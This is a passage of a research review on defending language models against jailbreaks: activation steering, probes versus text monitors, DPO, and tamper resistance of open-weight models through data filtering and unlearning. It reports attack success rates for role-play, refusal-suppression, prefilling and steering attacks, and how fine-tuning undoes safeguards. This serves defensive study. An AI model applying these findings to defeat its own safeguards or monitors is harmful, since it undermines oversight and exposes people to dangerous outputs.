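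The experiments compare AlphaSteer with adding the same refusal vector to every prompt. They measure defence as the share of jailbreak attempts, across seven kinds, that the model refused. They measure usefulness as the average score on four tests of instruction following, mathematics and willingness to answer harmless questions.

| Model | Defence: none, fixed vector, AlphaSteer | Usefulness: none, fixed vector, AlphaSteer |
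|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0%, 100%, 91.9% | 67.1, 29.1, 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6%, 100%, 97.3% | 77.6, 19.7, 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7%, 99.4%, 98.2% | 63.8, 2.4, 62.4 |

The trade-off is extreme with the fixed vector, but AlphaSteer avoids nearly all of it. It lowered compliance with harmless but suspicious-sounding questions by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points.

Usefulness also extended beyond the training prompts. When Sheng and colleagues removed all mathematics from the harmless set, scores on school mathematics stayed at 84% for Llama and fell from 95% to 91% for Qwen. By their measure, the remaining data covered 0.92 of the mathematics activations, down from 0.97. The activations of ordinary questions apparently have a broad span, which helps usefulness but also gives attackers more room.

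The training data contained none of the seven attack methods, so the defence generalises. How well it generalises depends on the strength, which the developer has to choose by testing. A further attack scrambles the text of the request. Against one variant of it, Llama refused 0% of requests at a strength of 0.4, 18% at 0.45 and 84% at the default of 0.5. Against another, it refused 2%, 49% and 99%. A developer who had chosen 0.4 because it stopped other attacks would have had almost no protection against these two variants.

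Sheng and colleagues also ran one adaptive test, in which the GCG attack had full access to the model and the steering. With their steering, the model resisted 95.5% of attempts, compared with 79.5% with the fixed vector and 57.5% with no defence. However, the attack ran for only 200 steps, and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had at first looked about as strong.

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the null-space constraint to models that read images and adds a training term that discourages activations from pointing along directions linked to jailbreaks. The added term may improve safety, but the algebraic guarantee still applies only to the harmless data.

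### Activations that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu proved in April 2026, in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, that steering almost surely moves a model's activations to points that no prompt can produce. The title means that the function from prompts to activations is not surjective, so its outputs do not include every point in the activation space.

Prompts consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are only countably many, and finitely many if they have a maximum length. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position, while the space of activations is continuous. Prompts can therefore produce almost none of the activations in that space.

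This doesn't yet rule out a match, because the steering vector isn't random. It usually comes from the model's own activations. So Mishra and colleagues take two different prompts, steer the model on the first, and define

g = ‖activation on the second prompt − steered activation on the first‖²

A match means g = 0, where g is a function of the model's weights. If the network uses smooth functions such as tanh, g is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. For example, y − x² is zero only along a curve, and a random point in the plane has probability zero of landing on that curve.

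Mishra and colleagues then need only one setting of the weights for which g isn't zero, and they construct such settings by hand. So for randomly chosen weights, the probability of a match between these two prompts is zero. Since there are only countably many pairs of prompts, the probability that at least one pair matches is also zero. An earlier result, that ordinary training doesn't create collisions between prompts, lets them extend the conclusion to trained models.

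They prove this for random vectors and for differences in means, provided the prompts in each contrasting set vary in length and wording. Someone could build a vector that forces a match at one position, but the activations would then almost surely differ at the next.

### Three small models

Mishra and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. In each model, they steered activations to remove refusal on ten harmful prompts and to add an "evil" persona on ten others. They then tried to recover the prompts from the activations with SipIt, an algorithm that goes through the vocabulary at each position until a token reproduces the activation. SipIt recovered every prompt from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

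When they picked the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering. SipIt assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so they also tried placing up to 64 examples of harmful answers before the request. On Llama, 32 or more examples often overcame refusal, but the activations moved further from the steered ones as they added examples.

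The two ways of getting the model to stop refusing therefore produced different activations. In another test, Llama was told to copy a steered answer and did so word for word, but its activations still didn't match those from steering. These results fit the theorem, but they also show that it implies little about behaviour, since very different activations produced exactly the same text.

The theorem would hold even for a steering vector far too short to change a single word of the output. Almost surely no prompt produces the resulting activation exactly, but the original prompt produces nearly the same activation and the same answer. A useful claim about behaviour would require proving a minimum distance between steered activations and those of every prompt. Mishra and colleagues leave such near matches to future work. The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, while computers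 round them. The researchers got similar results when they tested a version of Llama with heavily rounded weights, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

The proof shows that steering can put a model in an internal state that no prompt exactly reproduces, so a successful attack on activations doesn't by itself prove that a text attack exists. In one comparison on 572 harmful prompts, a prefilling attack succeeded 77% to 99.7% of the time against six ordinary models, and steering succeeded at least 98% of the time. A seventh model, a version of Llama-3-8B trained to withstand disturbances to its activations, resisted every prefilling attempt, but steering succeeded against it 91% of the time. Some of these rates may be too high because the responses were checked only for standard refusal phrases. Steering broke all seven models, so a tester with only that result could not have identified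 the one that resisted prefilling.

These results do not show that steering is a safer defence. An attacker can still search for a prompt that puts the steered model into a state that leads to a harmful answer, and the results do not establish whether such a prompt exists.

### Steering that imitates a prompt

If steering and prompting can have the same effect, it should be possible to build steering that closely imitates a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, start from an answer that a model wrote under an instruction such as "flatter the user". If that answer is run through the model with and without the instruction, the difference between the two activations at each token is exactly the steering that the instruction produced.

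This difference turned out to be large at some tokens and almost nothing at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their replacement, called PSR, lets the strength depend on the activation:

h′ = h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b are learned. If w·h + b is negative, the token receives no steering. One form of training minimises the squared distance between the steered activations and the prompted ones.

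PSR outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks, especially among coherent answers, and compared favourably with prompting on two of them. According to Mishra and colleagues' argument, the imitation should almost never be exact, but an approximation is enough to carry over much of the behaviour. This makes the open question about near matches very important.

Steering doesn't always need to produce activations close to those from prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte also trained some versions only to make the prompted answer likely, and these sometimes worked better for behaviours that a single direction describes badly.

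### Recovering from steering

A steering vector that changes the next token may not control the whole answer, because the model also reads what it has already written, and this can pull it back towards its original task. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* by asking models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards something unrelated. They took the steering vectors from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, often with a recognisable meaning.

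In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while steering pushed its output towards body positions. It began by writing about standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a reasonable explanation while the steering was still on. The second attempt still included a stray reference to a law of optics, but a judge model scored it 75 out of 100, compared with 0 for the first.

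Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% its last attempt was better than its first. Four smaller models improved on their first attempt in less than 1% of steered answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The researchers set the steering strength so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100. Much stronger steering produced repetitive text and fewer recoveries.

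These percentages count only recoveries stated explicitly in the model's output, so the model may have returned to the subject more often. A recovery counts as successful if it improves the score, even if the score is still low.

The model seems to restart mostly because of the off-topic text already in its context. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the opening of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, more often than the steered model did in the same test. Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. With the same steering active, text improved about twice as much after a natural correction as after an on-topic opening of the same length. Setting 26 related features to zero reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, so those features explain only part of the effect.

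An instruction in the prompt had a larger effect. When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself digressing, the recovery rate rose to 14.8%. Someone with access only to text can therefore weaken an edit to the activations, at least when the edit pushes the model off topic. The rate may differ for refusal steering, because a refusal is often a single short sentence that leaves little time to recover. But when steering is meant to control long answers, a guarantee about the first token does not cover the rest of the answer.

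## Steering and probes compared with fine-tuning and text monitors

Researchers usually compare a new steering method with other steering methods, and a new filter with other filters, and each comparison uses its own models and data. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (September 2026), Guan, Chen and Pan ran the same tests on internal and behavioural methods. They trained one fine-tuning method and three steering methods on the same 5,406 pairs of answers, each with a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. They also compared probes with text monitors, which are classifiers that read the conversation.

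### Four ways to use the same pairs

The fine-tuning method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Earlier methods trained a separate model to score answers as people would, then used reinforcement learning to raise that score, r, without moving far from the original model. The ideal result of the second step gives each answer y to a prompt x the probability

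π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the original model's probability, β sets the penalty for moving away from it, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt. The preference loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so Z(x) cancels and developers can train the model directly on the pairs.

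Guan and colleagues set β to 0.1. If training has made the safe answer ten times as likely as before and the unsafe one a tenth as likely, the scores differ by 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46. The loss on that pair has then fallen from 0.69 to 0.49, and the pair's effect on each weight update has fallen by about a fifth. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

The three steering methods leave the weights alone:

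- Contrastive activation addition (CAA), from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), is simple vector addition. The vector is the difference between the mean activations on safe and unsafe answers.
- Probe-based steering trains a linear probe to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, then adds a vector in the direction of the probe's weights.
- Flow steering moves the activation in several small steps, and a small network calculates each step from the current activation.

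With N steps and a total strength T, each step of flow steering is

h ← h + (T/N) · v(h, t)

where v is the network's output and t records how far the process has got. If v were always the same vector, the steps would add up to T·v, which is ordinary steering. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) proposed this version in *Beyond Steering Vector* and tested it on AxBench, a benchmark for adding a described concept to fluent, relevant answers. It scored 1.015 out of 2 on a small Gemma model, against 0.762 for simply asking in the prompt. On a larger one the lead was only 1.113 to 1.091. They trained on examples of the desired text alone, whereas Guan and colleagues used a simpler network that learns to carry "unsafe" activations to "safe" ones, so a weak result for the adaptation may not apply to the original.

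### What each method prevented

The control tests used three open-weight models: the 1.5-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and Llama-3.1-8B. Each received 313 harmful requests under two fixed jailbreaks, one based on role-play and one on refusal suppression. A language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched a human reviewer's on 98.6% of 624 answers. That rate may be too high, because the team compared three versions of the judge's instructions on those same answers before keeping one.

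They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 harmless instructions and answers and tested again, without repeating DPO or recalculating the steering. These are averages over the three models, before and after that harmless fine-tuning:

| Method | Role-play ASR | Refusal-suppression ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.1% → 73.5% | 28.8% → 39.4% | 20.5% → 16.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% → 43.6% | 1.7% → 14.9% | 27.7% → 17.5% |
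| CAA | 40.7% → 73.9% | 29.1% → 39.8% | 21.7% → 16.4% |
| Probe-based steering | 40.9% → 73.5% | 28.9% → 39.1% | 20.3% → 16.4% |
| Flow steering | 30.8% → 60.2% | 19.8% → 35.8% | 28.1% → 30.8% |

DPO did best on both attacks at both stages. Flow steering prevented about a quarter of the successful role-play attacks, and the two simpler methods prevented almost none.

The same fine-tuning that raised DPO's rate from 2.7% to 43.6% also raised the base model's rate by 32 points, so most of the increase was not specific to DPO. DPO kept most of its advantage over the base model, which fell from 38.4 to 29.9 points on role-play and from 27.1 to 24.5 on refusal suppression. Flow steering's advantage grew from 10.3 to 13.3 points on role-play but fell from 9.0 to 3.6 on refusal suppression.

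The averages also combine very different results across models. After harmless fine-tuning, role-play attacks succeeded against DPO 2.9% of the time on Llama and 86.9% of the time on the larger Qwen. On Llama, their success rate against flow steering fell from 15.3% to 9.9%. When Guan and colleagues steered at an earlier layer, the rate was lower before fine-tuning, at 7.7%, but rose to 71.2% afterward. A developer who chose the layer using only the first test would therefore have chosen the one that held up worse after fine-tuning.

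Fine-tuning can weaken the effect of steering even though the edit is not in the weights being trained, because the layers around the edit change. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) studied edits written permanently into the weights. After an edit that removed refusal, further fine-tuning brought back 69% of the lost behaviour through a different route, since the paper's measure of how far the weights had returned along the edited direction was only 0.010.

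Over-refusal varied as much as safety did. The smallest model already refused 47.6% of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts, and DPO raised this to 69.2% and flow steering to 63.2%. On Llama, DPO lowered the rate from 10.8% to 8.8%, while flow steering raised it to 14.8%.

Flow steering also lowered the smallest model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by 14 points, while DPO did not lower it. Flow steering's average scores barely changed after the harmless fine-tuning, but it's better not to rely on this apparent stability. The smallest model's three capability scores with flow steering are identical to the last digit before and after the fine-tuning, which would be a strange coincidence given that the base model's score on school mathematics fell from 61.5% to 41.0%.

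### The low-data advantage

Flow steering came out ahead of DPO when there were few training pairs. On the smallest model, with pairs filtered to contain one clearly safe and one clearly unsafe answer, the refusal-suppression attack succeeded at these rates:

| Training pairs | DPO | Flow steering | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.9% | 31.8% | 34.5% |
| 200 | 33.5% | 27.4% | 34.0% |
| 500 | 28.8% | 27.6% | 34.3% |
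| 1,000 | 24.0% | 26.3% | 34.6% |
| 2,000 | 12.8% | 26.9% | 34.3% |
| 5,406 | 0.3% | 25.6% | 34.9% |

The undefended rate was 34.9%, so flow steering gets most of its modest benefit with 200 pairs. DPO overtakes it between 500 and 1,000 pairs.

Part of this difference may come from the training schedule. DPO used batches of 256 pairs and went through the data twice, so with 200 pairs it made only about two weight updates. Flow steering used small batches and ten passes, so it made a few hundred. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they compared fixed training recipes and did not hold computation constant. DPO might do much better on 200 pairs if trained for longer.

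Filtering the preference pairs also helped DPO. On Llama, training on the 5,406 filtered pairs reduced the success rates of both attacks to 0%, while training on the full set of 63,094 pairs left them at 2.9% and 12.5%.

DPO also usually carried over better than flow steering from one kind of harm to another. Training Llama with DPO only on pairs about physical harm cut the success rate of general harmful requests from 37.3% to 8.0%, while flow steering cut it to 33.8%. But DPO could fail even on the kind of harm it was trained on. Training the larger Qwen on 787 pairs about cybercrime changed the success rate of cybercrime requests from 37.3% to 38.3%.

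### Why vector addition did so little

The results for CAA are hard to reconcile with those of other steering experiments. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, a fixed refusal vector made the same Llama model refuse every jailbreak, though it also ruined the model's usefulness.

One difference is strength. Guan and colleagues scaled their vectors to length 1, usually much shorter than the activations in such models, and added them once. A later sweep tested up to four times that strength. The increase helped a little at some layers of the smallest Qwen, but it could backfire on Llama. At one Llama layer, the vector made the model more willing to answer everything, so the success rate over a mixture of jailbreaks rose from 38.8% to 61.8% while over-refusal fell from 11.5% to 2.0%.

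The direction was probably also wrong. Sheng and colleagues' vector represents refusal, but this one comes from the last token of finished answers, after the model has already refused or complied. Giving every method the same pairs of answers is fair in one sense, but DPO was designed for such pairs, whereas a refusal vector needs contrasting requests.

### Side effects of steering

A stronger vector also risks changing behaviours other than the intended one. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) measured this with five steering methods, three models and 18 datasets. Its effectiveness score is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, so going from 60% to 80% scores 0.5. Its "entanglement" score is the root mean square of the changes in all the other scores. If there are two other scores, and one rises by 3 points while the other falls by 4, entanglement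 is about 3.5 points.

Steering barely affected reasoning, with average entanglement below 2%. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, got worse by up to 76%. Steering against invented facts shifted political answers by up to 28% to the left in one model and 25% to the right in another. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering against answers that contradict the supplied text left the model partly jailbroken, even when the steering ran only on prompts that resembled its target.

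Restricting the edit in this way usually reduced side effects without eliminating them. It worked badly for bias, because prompts about bias were too similar to ordinary ones, so the edit ran on those too. For refusal, Siu and colleagues tested only removal, which lowered scores on everyday moral judgments by up to 26%. Removing refusal is an attack, and the figure may differ for steering that strengthens refusal.

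In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured how CAA vectors for traits unrelated to safety affect it. Across six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, steering raised jailbreak success by as much as 57% and lowered it by as much as 50%, depending on the trait. Qwen 14B complied with 4% of plain harmful requests without steering and 42% when steered towards "self-awareness". Vectors that made jailbreaks less successful could also make the model refuse harmless requests more often.

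Under one type of attack, the cosine similarity between a steering vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on safety, in every model except the smallest. Yet removing the refusal component from each vector reduced those effects by only about 15–25% in most models, so a vector at right angles to the refusal direction can still weaken refusal. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves further directions, or that later layers recreate the component. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors meant to make a model more compliant or produce a particular data format also weaken safety, with adaptive attacks succeeding up to 99% of the time.

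In August 2026, Li and Kasneci, in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026), offered a repair. They search for a direction to remove from the steering vector so that the model keeps its usual refusals, subject to limits on how much the intended effect may change and how much over-refusal may rise. These are average attack success rates:

| Model | No steering | Steering | Refusal component removed | Learned direction removed |
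|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The repair works well, including against types of attack that were not in its training data, but it comes with no guarantee. Li and Kasneci note that the search may miss the best direction and may not meet its limits exactly. Much like safety fine-tuning, the repair also needs harmful prompts and the model's own refusals as training material.

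### Probes against text monitors

Probes came much closer to matching text monitors than steering came to matching fine-tuning. Guan and colleagues trained four linear-style probes on activations from layer 48 of Qwen2.5-32B and compared them with two text monitors. One was a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same data, and the other was Qwen3Guard, a ready-made 4-billion-parameter safety classifier. The test set contained 829 answers that Qwen2.5-32B had written under the two jailbreaks.

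The probes differ in how they combine scores from individual tokens. One averages the activations over the whole conversation. The "rolling" probe averages the token scores in each stretch of 16 tokens and takes the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere doesn't dilute the score of a short harmful passage. For example, if 16 consecutive tokens of a 400-token text score 5 and the rest score −1, the overall average is −0.76, but the rolling score is 5.

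| Monitor | AUROC, complete answers | Harmful answers caught while the model writes | Typical point of first alarm | Safe answers flagged while the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29.1% | 8.1% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

The point of first alarm is the median share of the answer already written. An early alarm doesn't necessarily come before the harmful part.

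The AUROC gap between 0.982 and 0.996 corresponds to a large difference in false alarms at a working threshold. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of safe answers, the averaging probe flagged 19.0% of them and Qwen3Guard 5.6%, while both caught about 97–99% of the harmful ones. The team set these thresholds using only 51 safe answers, which partly explains why the false alarm rates exceeded the target. While the model was still writing, the rolling probe was a viable alternative, catching slightly fewer harmful answers but raising far fewer false alarms.

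The probes' clearest advantage is that they need far less computation. The rolling probe needs about 4.5 million arithmetic operations per conversation, while Qwen3Guard needs about 3.4 trillion, roughly 755,000 times as many. A developer's overall saving is proportionally much smaller, because the 32-billion-parameter model itself needs about 28 trillion operations to process a conversation of this length. Replacing the text monitor with the probe would save the equivalent of about an eighth of the model's computation, which is still a lot for a large service.

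Two other teams found a similar trade-off. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that probes matched medium-sized text monitors with about a millionth of the computation. But when false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless cases, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best text monitor caught 55%. At Google, Kramár and colleagues got the best results by running a probe first, as Anthropic's deployed classifiers do, and sending only the uncertain cases to a language model. One such combination did better than the language model alone with about a fiftieth of the computation. They also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and their methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

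### Using a monitor to block answers

Guan and colleagues then used the rolling probe to offset the safety damage from harmless fine-tuning, replacing any finished answer that the probe flagged with a refusal. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen with DPO, this cut the average success rate of the two jailbreaks after fine-tuning from 50.0% to 4.2%, while over-refusal rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. Asking the model to rewrite the flagged answer safely worked as well on this model but less reliably on others. Strengthening flow steering after an alarm sometimes made things worse.

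With flow steering in place of DPO, blocking cut the rate from 63.9% to 5.6%. The two methods' rates were 14 points apart before blocking and within 2 points after it, so most of the reduction came from the monitor.

Blocking also worked with Qwen3Guard as the monitor instead of the rolling probe. On the smallest model with DPO, blocking with either monitor reduced the rate for the role-play attack from 18.5% to 2.2%. For refusal suppression, Qwen3Guard reduced the rate from 9.6% to 1.6%, while the probe reduced it to 3.5%.

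These experiments also gave up the probe's main advantage, which is that it needs little computation. The probe was trained on activations from the 32-billion-parameter model, so the team ran every answer from the smaller models through that larger model, which takes about eight times as much computation as Qwen3Guard. The harmless fine-tuning therefore never changed the model whose activations the probe used. A probe on the fine-tuned model's own activations would need little computation, but the experiments didn't test whether it would work despite any changes from the training.

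### How far the comparison reaches

The control tests used models with up to 14 billion parameters and the monitoring tests used models with up to 32 billion, so the rankings may not hold for the much larger models that companies deploy. Many of the control results come from a single training run. The selection of steering methods was also narrow, omitting circuit breakers and AlphaSteer, whose edit nearly vanishes on harmless prompts. A stronger internal method might have narrowed the gap with DPO.

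The attacks are a bigger limitation, because none adapted to the defence. If they had, DPO's 2.7% could have risen as sharply as the rates in Nasr and colleagues' tests did, so it deserves no more trust than a similar figure for steering would. The formal bounds on steering, which rest on their own assumptions, don't resolve this uncertainty either.

In this comparison, internal methods were useful because probes need little compute, flow steering benefited somewhat from a few hundred good examples, and a probe could catch failures that remained after fine-tuning. None of these advantages provides a stronger guarantee. The safety figures for both internal and behavioural methods are rates measured against fixed attacks, and the behavioural method did better on most of these figures.

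## Safeguards in models whose weights are public

Guan and colleagues assume in their comparison that the developer runs the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filters and other external safeguards are "trivial" to disable once the weights are public. Circuit breakers change the weights themselves, so every copy of the model includes them, which should give them a clear advantage over filters here. But every copy also includes ordinary safety fine-tuning, and users can keep training their copies.

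Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removing one difficult. Researchers call this difficulty tamper resistance and usually measure it in training steps or tokens.

### Leaving the material out

One way to make misuse harder is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used the full dataset for some models and removed documents related to biological threats for others.

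The stronger of the two main filters removes every document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. On a labelled test set, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but about half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The weaker filter uses the same list, but in the final stage of training a small classifier re-checks the flagged documents and restores the harmless ones.

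Filtering added less than 1% to the computation, but a developer with a finished model has to train a new one to use filtering, which took about five days on 128 chips for a model of this size. Adding circuit breakers to a finished model takes only minutes.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with two defences applied after training. The first, circuit breaking, reroutes activations on harmful text. The second combines circuit breaking with latent adversarial training (LAT), in which an algorithm searches for changes to the activations that bring out the unwanted behaviour, and the model learns to behave well despite them. LAT aims to suppress abilities that the training prompts alone would not reveal.

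### A harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge

To avoid testing for dangerous knowledge directly, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless biology. Experts consider this biology a reasonable proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons.

The test is easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. Three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly from the answer options alone, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those and kept the other 868. They also made a second version in which the model rates how likely each answer is without seeing the other options, and the most likely one counts as its choice. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

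| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Stronger filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the model rated answers separately, filtering brought the score down to chance. On multiple choice, filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. Some of the remaining advantage may come from guessing, because the researchers dropped a question only if all three models had guessed it. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple choice and slightly worse when the model rated answers separately.

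These models are also much weaker than current ones. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full test, so a filter had little knowledge to remove.

### Fine-tuning the copies

The main test was to fine-tune each model on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects, over about 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breakers or LAT.

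The other fine-tuning test used encyclopedia text unrelated to the filtered subjects. The filtered models' scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without LAT. The encyclopedia text could hardly have taught the circuit-broken models the missing biology, so the knowledge must have been in their weights all along. A company that adapts a circuit-broken model to its own documents could therefore remove the protection without meaning to.

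Filtering was less effective when the attacker could change activations directly. On multiple-choice questions, this attack worked surprisingly well against the filtered models, and circuit breaking with LAT resisted it better. The attack failed when the models rated each answer separately, so O'Brien and colleagues suspected that it had brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Filtering also protected less well than circuit breaking when the prompt contained 16 worked examples.

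Filtering training data seems to work much better against some harms than others. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text did not make models reliably safer, and some of the filtered models were easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a small share of documents but can pick up a tendency such as rudeness almost anywhere in the data. Results vary even for knowledge, and Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss.

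### Knowledge that stays in the weights

In a large model, nobody can look at the weights and see whether a fact is there. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough to make this possible. Each had two layers and learned to recognise a logical formula such as

(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈)

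Each bracket is a clause and stands in for one concept. The first layer's weights show which clauses the network has learned.

Researchers removed one clause from the network in three ways, choosing settings at which it no longer detected that clause but still recognised the others. Gradient ascent changes the weights to increase the network's error on examples of the clause. The task vector method measures how further training on the clause changes the weights, then subtracts that change from the original weights. Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original, using only data without the clause.

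They then trained the networks for up to 60 more passes through the data and recorded when each one detected the lost clause 80% of the time.

| Method of removal | Passes needed, training on the lost clause | Passes needed, training only on other clauses | Distance from original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 (54% of runs never recovered) | 0.000–0.002 |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) | 0.004–0.017 |
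| Distillation | 17 | No run recovered | 0.989–1.013 |

The distance is 0 if the weights for the clause still point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. After gradient ascent, the network behaved as though the clause were gone, but the weights that encoded it had barely moved. Training on other clauses often brought the clause back, much as training on encyclopedia text undid circuit breaking.

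Kodama and colleagues explain the recovery as a reversal of the removal, because further training moved the weights almost entirely along the same line as removal had. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because their measure ignores whether the weights moved forwards or backwards along that line. The measure would also be high if removal and retraining each shifted all of a clause's weights by similar amounts.

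The distilled network is the closest match to a filtered model because its training never included the clause. It did not recover the clause from unrelated data, but learned it in 17 passes once it had examples. Missing knowledge takes longer to restore than hidden knowledge, but training can still supply it.

### Zero information and one training step

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that an attacker does not always need many steps to teach a subject to a model that contains no information about it. Their example is a model with a single weight, a, that outputs a·x, where x is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is always x.

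If the developer releases the model with a = 0, it outputs 0 every time and reveals nothing about the answer. The squared-error loss is

½(a − 1)²

At a = 0 the slope of this loss is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then always right. The same can happen after perfect filtering if a starts at zero and the remaining data doesn't change it.

Suppose that the model has two weights and outputs a·b·x. It outputs 0 when (a, b) is either (0, 1) or (0, 0). From (0, 1), one training step gives (1, 1) and a perfect model. From (0, 0), both gradients are zero, so gradient-based training never changes the weights. Neither release contains any information about the answer, but only the second resists this attack. A guarantee would therefore need to limit how the model can change during training, which measuring its contents at release does not do.

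Rosati and colleagues then retested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models. The weights of a transformer can take many different forms that give exactly the same outputs but respond differently to training. These are the results after 293 steps, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
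| Filtered, in a form that learns faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, in a form that learns more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Changing the form of the weights took almost no resources and did not change either model's original answers. It nearly eliminated the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models on the training questions, and slowing the unfiltered model reversed their order on new questions. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance after accounting for the form of the weights.

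The table doesn't fully support that. Accuracy on the training questions partly measures memorisation, and on new questions the faster filtered model was still six points behind the ordinary unfiltered one, though that gap is uncertain with only three runs. The comparison also gives the attacker a helpful form of the filtered model but not of the unfiltered one, and an attack of 293 steps is short compared with one of 10,000. The retest does show that the number of steps a model resists depends partly on arbitrary choices in how its weights are written, so the 10,000-step result can't serve as a guarantee.

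An earlier comparison also found much less resistance. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted the steps each model needed to reach 60% on WMDP-Bio under several training settings. In one setting, the filtered model took an average of 126 steps, Llama-3.1-8B with rerouting took 23, and the same Llama model without a defence took 10. In another, the filtered model had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps. The filtered model's starting score of about 41% suggests that this test included the questions that models can guess, which would make 60% easier to reach. The Llama models also knew more to begin with, so their comparison with the filtered model is rough.

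### What recovery costs

Even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning costs little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for one of the *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning runs would cost about $50. This assumes that the attacker has suitable data and knows how to use it. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

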